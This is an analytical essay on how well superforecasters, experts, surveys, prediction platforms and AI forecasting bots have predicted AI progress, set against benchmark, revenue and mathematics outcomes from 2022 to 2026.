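When events are unlikely, a few years of results will usually make the no-change forecast look better than it is. Suppose ten questions each ask about a different disaster with a 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 2% to each is exactly right, while the no-change forecast in effect answers 0%. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of the disasters happens, in which case the no-change forecast gets a perfect score and the better forecaster gets a very slightly worse one. If any of them does happen, the no-change forecast receives a large penalty, which is infinite under the logarithmic score.

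Slow variables are a fairer test because a forecaster can go wrong in either direction. Direct capture of carbon dioxide was still roughly 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, so the no-change forecast was almost exactly right. Participants had expected planned new plants to be working within two years.

How well the algorithms would forecast AI depends on details missing from the institute's summary. It leaves out how many years of data the trend algorithm used, whether that algorithm extended percentages or log-odds, and how wide a range each algorithm put around its central forecast. The analysts needed that range to score the algorithms against people who gave five numbers. The summary also omits the algorithms' results on the AI questions alone.

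It is still fairly clear that the no-change forecast did worse than the superforecasters on the AI questions. Benchmark records only go up, and the real scores were well above what superforecasters thought most likely, so a forecast that left the scores at their 2022 level must have been further off. On the Olympiad question, it predicted no gold medal, which is worse than giving one a 2.3% chance. Its good overall result must have come from other subjects.

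The trend algorithm is harder to judge because its forecast for 2024 depended mostly on whether the data stopped before or after one announcement, as with o3 and FrontierMath. Around the end of June 2022, when the tournament had just begun, Google's model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50%. An algorithm using earlier data would have had almost no progress to extend. If the data included Minerva, another jump of the same size, in either percentage points or log-odds, would lead to a forecast of 93%.

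In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Most of them had probably not taken that new result into account. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

In 2022, nobody had a yearly series of AI scores on the Olympiad, so an analyst would have had to construct a trend from other tests, and the forecast would no longer have come from a simple rule.

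For AI alone, the closest comparison between people and trends comes from the questions about computing, where superforecasters expected spending to grow far more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. They also started from a lower figure, putting spending on the largest training runs at $35 million, against $60 million for both the experts and Epoch AI, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. By 2023, the tournament's forecast of the most expensive training run up to 2024 had already proved wrong, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The amount of computing that a dollar could buy had also moved outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Continuing the recent trend would have forecast these inputs better.

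### Limits of the comparison

Participants could not change their answers after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters revised their forecasts as news came in and were far more accurate by a question's last week, so constant updating may be a large part of their skill. The tournament instead asked for a single forecast of the next two to three years. That makes it a fair comparison with an algorithm whose data stops at the same date, but it doesn't test how well superforecasters could do if they were paid to follow AI month by month.

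The experts were not representative of their fields, as the Forecasting Research Institute itself says. Commenters on its announcement quote figures from the report showing that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suggests that experts who spend many hours arguing with strangers about the end of the world are likely to be open to unusual beliefs. If so, they may also have been more willing than their colleagues to expect fast progress in AI, and a random sample of AI researchers might have done worse on the four questions.

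The institute also chose which results to include in its summary, which gives probabilities for four AI outcomes although other indicators of AI progress had resolved too. The forecasts about computing were wrong as well, which suggests that the four are not a misleading selection, but scores for every AI question would be a better check.

### What carries over to AI forecasting

The tournament gives little reason to prefer experts or superforecasters for AI questions based on general reputation. The experts' advantage was consistent, but it came from a few linked questions and a self-selected group. People's past forecasts about AI are a better guide to whom to ask than their titles, but accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Participants who did well on the resolved questions were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than the rest.

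The gain from taking the median carries over only partly. Averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares, and both groups were too cautious on the four AI questions. An equal mixture of their probabilities assigns about 17% to the outcomes that occurred, which is better than the superforecasters' 9.7% but worse than the experts' 24.6%. A better forecast would have needed information from outside the pool.

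For AI, the obvious simple algorithm is to extrapolate a measured trend. We can't tell from the tournament how much this would have helped in 2022, because some of the data series were short or broken by sudden jumps, and one did not exist. Analysts have much longer series today.

More results will come in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Another question relies on criteria that other people can check rather than on one person's statement. It asks when a single system will pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn an old Atari game from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060.

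## How accurate have surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms been about AI?

The 2022 tournament collected only one set of answers. Other organisers have asked groups of forecasters questions about AI every year or even every month, and enough of those questions have known answers to compare the groups' accuracy.

### Four benchmarks, forecast in 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up one of the earliest forecasting pools. In August 2021 his group asked people to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the tournament later used as well. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the AI. The platform Hypermind recruited 60 to 70 forecasters, who competed for $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per forecaster per question.

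| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If those ranges had been well calibrated and the four outcomes independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

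The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, which Google published on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But the same forecasters expected only about 52% by June 2025, so progress was nearly three years ahead of them either way. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected progress even that fast. He also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50% in 2026.

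Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several pools of forecasts with the second year's results for MATH and MMLU. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself, both forecasting in July 2022, did best. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two methods already in use would give 74.2%. The tournament's experts ranked below Metaculus and Steinhardt but above Hypermind, and did better than the tournament's superforecasters. This ranking rests on only two outcomes. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts for 2024 against Metaculus's newer forecast for that year.

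### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest surveyed people about what would happen in AI in 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 usable responses. Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter or from X, and most of those who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results. The table gives the median forecasts, and its last column covers the 111 to 149 people per question who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

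| Question (end of 2025) | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
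| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30, even starting from the scores OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. The forecast ranges were also about the right width.

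The FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, however. OpenAI announced o3's 24% score while the survey was open, and the 40% forecast combines answers from before and after the announcement. The median answer was about 30 points too low before it and about 10 points too high after it. Some of the reasoning was also careless. Several people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest the marking scheme allows. On Cybench, some kept their forecasts low because they thought companies would avoid publishing scores that might attract scrutiny.

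The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey told respondents that the three companies were earning $4.7 billion a year, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.75-fold. Cotra, who came third overall, forecast only $17 billion. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue.

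In a year of fast progress, people with short and long timelines forecast AI benchmarks about equally well. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014, and those who expected them later had +0.059, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. The gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). The short-timeline group generally forecast higher benchmark scores, but a person can also expect a long wait because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A year of benchmark results is therefore weak evidence of who is right about 2040.

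### A monthly panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. When a question asks for a quantity, each person gives a middle forecast and the values they think the quantity has a 25% and a 75% chance of staying below. The institute reports the median of the middle forecasts for each group. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on a survey, far less time than participants spent on the 2022 tournament.

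Many of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, yet events have already overtaken several of them.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
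| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. By the time the institute wrote up the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the panel's forecast for 2030. The miss is less striking than it sounds, because the set has only 15 problems. A reader noted below the write-up that four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five added only two. Todd, who sits on the panel, says the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%. The test changes its problems regularly, which may explain the difference, and both figures are well above 14%.

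The time-horizon forecast is a cleaner case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel knew that the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. They expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which meant doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run trend from early 2025. The recent pace, a doubling every four months, would have given a little over six hours. Three weeks into the survey, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all the rise the panel had expected for the year had already happened. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked on track in October.

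A list of overtaken forecasts exaggerates the panel's error, because a forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. If those figures are too high, nobody will know for years. The time-horizon and revenue questions are better evidence because their deadlines were less than two years away, and the panel's forecasts were too low on both.

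LEAP also asked when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in July 2026 that the best systems had probably drawn level. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to how people read those dates. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many who gave an early date also thought the milestone would mean little. It also argues that dozens of AI entries compete against one set of human answers from 2024, so one will eventually get ahead by luck. The company has an interest in the matter, but this second objection is sound. It doesn't make the experts' date of 2030 more accurate, though, since they were forecasting this benchmark with its known faults.

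### How far the panel has moved

In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrank by about half in nine months.

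Superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. The median forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. A trend line that starts from Mythos's 3.1 hours and doubles every four months reaches eight hours in autumn 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

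These are modest changes for people who had just watched several of their forecasts fail early. One reason may be that the experts disagree so much. About half of the total variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median can hardly move even when individual experts change their minds a lot in opposite directions. In this case, 74% of those who answered twice stayed within one level of their first rating, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level.

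### A vote share reported as a probability

One LEAP result was later corrected. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

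The survey instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a forecast of a vote. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that only 5% will. That expert's expected vote share is 22%. Another expert is certain that the picture will be muddled and that 22% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both answer 22%, but the first sees a one-in-five chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid and the second sees none.

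A reader raised the problem within days of publication, and the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the AI Futures Project's model, later published a full explanation of the error. The 23% can still be scored against the actual vote in 2030, but citing it as the experts' odds of rapid progress repeats the original mistake.

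### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest pools consist of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed 352 of them in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from 2024.

Combining survey respondents' answers involves more than taking a median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. An analyst fits a smooth curve through each person's three points, then combines the curves into one. Both steps require the analyst to make choices that the respondents never made.

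The answers also depend heavily on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), researchers surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But the same researchers put the full automation of labour much later, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between the medians. It is hard to see how machines could do every task better than people while some occupation remained impossible to automate for two more generations. A forecast that changes this much with the phrasing is a poor basis for planning, even if the average of thousands of answers looks precise.

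Some shorter-range answers can already be checked. In 2023 the researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model (train an existing one further to adapt it). By the end of 2025 an AI had outscored the human reference on RE-Bench, which includes a task of this kind.

The researchers' largest error was on mathematics. According to Todd, their median forecast in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had settled hundreds of other open problems.

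The other pools didn't expect this either. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI probably would not be able to write a paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. By the summer, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she thought that prediction had failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to expect the breakthroughs, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

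If the chance of a solution was the same in every year, a median date of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. The same calculation gives about 7% for LEAP's experts. A single miss at those odds could be bad luck, but this one is hard to explain that way because it came in the same year as the other misses and in the same direction.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus has a much better record overall than on AI. Across all questions, its forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.12, where lower is better. In May 2023 Metaculus examined its record on AI after a critic called its yes-or-no forecasts "near chance". Those forecasts scored 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that this score isn't like a coin flip and that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Metaculus is right that 0.207 is better than a coin flip, but someone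 who knows only the base rate can also score well below 0.25, so the gap alone is weak evidence of skill.

The forecasts of quantities did better. Metaculus reports a score of 0.096 on a measure that works like a Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. It argues that luck is less likely to produce a good score on this measure.

An average over all AI questions also hides errors that cancel out. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had resolved. Overall, the forecasts did not lean towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. The overestimates offset the underestimates, even though some were for measures that had little to do with AI, such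 as the total capacity of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

Prieto used a logarithmic score, where higher is better and zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, while the average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. The tournament's prize money doesn't seem to have helped. Accuracy didn't improve with more forecasters either, perhaps because every question already had at least 25. A group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on an earlier set of AI questions in 2019 and 2020. The questions were different, so the higher score may not be due to who answered.

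Most of these results predate the boom that followed ChatGPT. An early study, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that forecasters were overconfident and surprised in both directions. Metaculus has since done relatively well against other pools on the same questions, for example on Steinhardt's benchmarks for 2023, but that comparison involved only two outcomes.

There is much less evidence on prediction markets. Hypermind is the closest to a market among these pools, since its users earn money for accuracy, and it did worst in Steinhardt's comparison. Markets should have an advantage on AI because some people know the results of unreleased models. One participant in both Hypermind and the 2022 tournament commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public. Another commenter replied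 that trading on such knowledge is exactly what a market needs, and a third that it would break a promise to the company. As long as most insiders think it would break a promise, market prices won't reflect the best information about next year's benchmark scores.

### Which kinds of question pools got right

Sorting the forecasts by subject brings out more of a pattern than sorting them by pool.

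| Kind of question | Example | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks a year ahead | AI Digest respondents, OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Benchmarks several years ahead | LEAP experts, FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% in 2026 |
| Revenue | AI Digest respondents, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Adoption | Most LEAP panellists, share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
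| Public concern | AI Digest respondents, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | AI researchers, famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | 2026, apparently |

Pooled forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead were most accurate when the forecasters knew the latest scores. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted MATH scores poorly in 2021, when the new benchmark had almost no past results.

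Revenue forecasts for fixed dates have mostly been too low. After underestimating 2025 revenue, Cotra forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined in December 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly reached that by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be an overcorrection and his only forecast that was too high.

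The adoption miss is small in absolute terms and may not be a miss at all. Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a starting figure of 2% of US work hours, but a revised version of the source put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, a range wider than the forecast's error. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Public concern is the only subject in the table on which respondents expected too much change. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they may have assumed that other people would soon share their worry.

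In Todd's comparison of forecasts over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies expected it to be slightly faster. In LEAP's own figures, the gap between superforecasters and experts is small, and superforecasters were marginally closer on time horizons. Murphy and colleagues also found few statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.

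The difference between whole groups of forecasters was larger. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. More than seven months earlier, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. These newsletter readers were mostly junior and self-selected, but they correctly expected a higher score a year sooner than LEAP's leading experts and proven forecasters did.

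## Why did skilled forecasters expect slower AI progress than occurred?

Superforecasters are known for accurately predicting elections, treaties and wars, but they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. In one of his examples, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. AI seems to have solved one in September.

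The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also made large errors outside AI. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to change far more than it did, whereas on AI they keep expecting too little change. Whether forecasters should change their approach depends on why they were wrong, since a forecaster with a bad habit can drop it, but one who was only unlucky should carry on as before.

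### Habits from political forecasting

Most events that forecasters consider don't happen, so forecasters usually gain by leaning towards the status quo. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest between AI and professional forecasters resolved "no", and the share on Metaculus's main site is about 70%. Metaculus includes this lean in the instructions for its own AI forecasters. They must state what would happen if nothing changed and remember that good forecasters give that outcome extra weight "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

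This habit often improves forecasts. Metaculus describes a question about whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Musk had gone in the two previous years and often appeared with Donald Trump, so the professionals gave a 78% chance. The bots, which had found no report that Musk planned to go, gave 20%, and he did not attend.

With AI, however, "expect little change" can mean expecting either the level of capability or its growth rate to stay the same. If time horizons double every four months, a forecast that holds the level constant will be too low by a factor of eight after a year, while one that holds the growth rate constant will be right.

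A base rate can mislead in the same way. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the 26 years since the prize began, or about 4% a year. The forecasters' 5% is close to this rate, though they may have reached it another way. The base rate comes almost entirely from years when no AI could do research mathematics.

The way organisers chose superforecasters points to the same problem. A commenter on the essay *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that their AI forecasts are weak evidence because their forecasts about computing power were very wrong, they did not seem to know much about AI, and they earned their reputation by forecasting near-term political events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) had already described excellent forecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

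This can't be the whole explanation, because people without the habit also expected slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts thought 2030, according to 112.ua's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*. It happened in 2025. The superforecasters were off by ten years and the experts by five, so the experts shared about half of the superforecasters' error.

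Even people who forecast AI by extending trends underestimated its progress. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI agents had improved at coding faster than it had expected over the previous three to five months. A habit of expecting little change may explain why superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, but the trend forecasters did not have that habit.

### Old trends and percentage scores

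Todd expected fast AI progress but still underestimated it, and he has published his reasons. One was that he often forecast about halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

By February 2026 the slow trend implied a time horizon of 4.9 hours and the fast one 10.4. A forecaster who averaged the two on a log scale would have expected about 7 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12, though the true figure could be far from that. On a log scale, averaging the trends instead of following the fast one accounts for roughly 70% of the gap between 7 and 12 hours. The rest arose because progress was faster than even the fast trend, and Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

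His other mistake was to read benchmark scores on an ordinary percentage scale instead of in log-odds. The cost of this depends on the score:

| Last year | This year | Next year, adding the same points | Next year, multiplying the odds by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 36% |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 87% |

So we would expect people who think in percentage points to forecast too low on hard new benchmarks and slightly too high on nearly solved ones. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 roughly fits this. It included four benchmarks scored in percentages, and on three of them the best score at the start of the year was below 50%. The median forecast was too low for two of these, OSWorld and Cybench, and almost exact for the third, FrontierMath. On the fourth, SWE-bench Verified, the best score started at 55% and the median forecast was too high. But SWE-bench Verified also contains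 faulty questions that hold down the highest scores, and four benchmarks are too few to separate this effect from that of thinking in percentage points.

Neither mistake explains why the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still used the slow trend for time horizons in April 2026, more than a year after researchers noticed the faster one. Time horizons are not percentages, and the panel forecast the slow trend itself rather than a compromise. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

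Todd underestimated progress in mathematics for a different reason. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Better arithmetic wouldn't have corrected this mistaken belief about what the benchmark measured. The belief was still reasonable, because benchmarks have overstated AI's usefulness in other kinds of work, and discounting them usually seems right until the ability turns out to be real.

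### Errors that everyone shared

Averaging can't remove an error that experts, superforecasters and the public all share.

Forecasters share errors because they work from the same material. The AI Digest gave all its respondents the same outdated revenue figure, and everyone who follows AI sees the same few charts. AI forecasters can also pick up errors from people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress this, but *The copier line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench scores, also found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price in front of them and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster who copies the crowd adds almost no new information to a pool.

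Murphy and colleagues found that the panel's experts disagreed widely, so some of them were much closer to the truth than the median. Todd's forecast of six hours for the time horizon was one of the closer ones. Taking the median discards these forecasts unless the organiser knows beforehand whom to trust.

Pooling the forecasts didn't correct their errors because forecasters tended to make the same ones. This doesn't explain why they underestimated progress, so one of the other explanations must also apply.

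### The case that nothing went wrong

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. Their case is stronger than it looks from a list of failed forecasts.

Well-calibrated forecasters can still underestimate progress on many measures at once, because events with a 5% chance do happen, and in AI they tend to happen together. Suppose a forecaster answers twenty questions and sees a one-in-five chance of a fast year, in which nearly every measure beats its median forecast. If that year comes, nearly all twenty median forecasts will be too low. The forecaster will look biased but may have been perfectly calibrated. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.3, the twenty questions provide about as much information as three independent ones.

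The pattern of underestimates may partly reflect how critics chose their examples. Forecasters answer questions about dozens of subjects, and chance alone will produce a run of surprises in one direction in a few of them. Critics picked out AI after the surprises had happened. They also tend to list forecasts that events have overtaken, and a forecast for 2030 that is too high can't appear on such a list yet.

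Older records are also more mixed. In Metaculus's AI tournament, which began in 2019, forecasts overall did not lean towards fast or slow progress. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* jokingly credits only the 352 researchers Katja Grace asked in 2016 with predicting the AI revolution. She asked them when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry, writing high school essays and beating people at Angry Birds.

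This defence works well for the 2022 tournament, where four linked questions went wrong together, but less well when forecasters underestimate progress year after year. If each year had an independent one-in-five chance of fast progress, the chance of three fast years in a row would be 1 in 125. The years probably aren't independent, because fast progress tends to last, but then a good forecaster should expect more of it after the first fast year.

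Forecasters who take the possibility of a lasting fast period in AI seriously at the outset should think it more likely than not after a few years of surprisingly fast progress. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AI has entered such a period, and that results beat the median forecast in 90% of years during a fast period and 40% of years otherwise. Each year that results beat the forecast multiplies the odds of a fast period by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The probability rises from 20% to 36% after one such year, 56% after two and 74% after three. These starting numbers are invented for illustration.

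Todd changed his forecasts in about this way. The panel mostly had not done so by April 2026, when it extended the slow trend for time horizons. Bad luck is therefore a fair explanation for the first misses but a poor one for the later ones. However, the evidence against the panel comes mainly from a few questions with short deadlines.

### Overconfidence and the forecasts that were too high

Forecasters may also be overconfident about both slow and fast progress. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, ran a survey that asked for 90% intervals on questions about AI. He found overconfidence in both directions, meaning that too many outcomes fell outside the intervals, some above and some below.

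The AI Digest's respondents largely avoided this fault. Across the seven questions described earlier, their 80% ranges contained the outcome 77% of the time on average. The lowest figure was 58%, for revenue, where the outdated baseline had shifted everyone's range. However, these figures cover only the respondents who chose to give a range, and they may have thought harder than the others.

Overconfidence also doesn't explain the direction of the misses. Todd scored five of his formal forecasts, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. Steinhardt's forecasters missed twice in 2022, both times too low. One group could easily miss twice in the same direction by chance, but nearly every group's misses on capabilities were underestimates.

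Some forecasts were too high. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because of the benchmark's faulty questions. They also overestimated public concern about AI.

Most skilled forecasters correctly expected no large effects on the economy as a whole by now, while public figures expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 high-profile predictions, five of which had been settled by September. Four of those were wrong, including the claims that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. Because the Ledger collects the most high-profile claims, its success rate of one in five doesn't show how often forecasters in general expect too much.

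Skilled forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were about right on how quickly it would change the economy. A habit of expecting little change would produce this pattern, while overconfidence alone would not. Employment and output do change slowly, so the habit makes forecasts of them more accurate, but it makes forecasts of benchmark scores too low. Trend-followers may have the opposite problem, since Nardo argues that their method fails on politics.

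### AI forecasters as a test

AI forecasters can help check some of these explanations because they don't run out of time or patience. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's forecaster how likely it was that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and answered 7%. A rival AI forecaster from the company Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

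Metaculus tests such systems against ten of its best human forecasters. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing their answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't help them qualify. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The score on a question is

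100 × ln(bots' probability for the outcome / professionals' probability for the outcome)

A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the professionals were more accurate. If professionals give 80% to what happened and bots give it 72%, the score is −10.5. The table converts the average scores into how much less probability the bots typically gave to what happened. The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

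| Season | Bot team's average score | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

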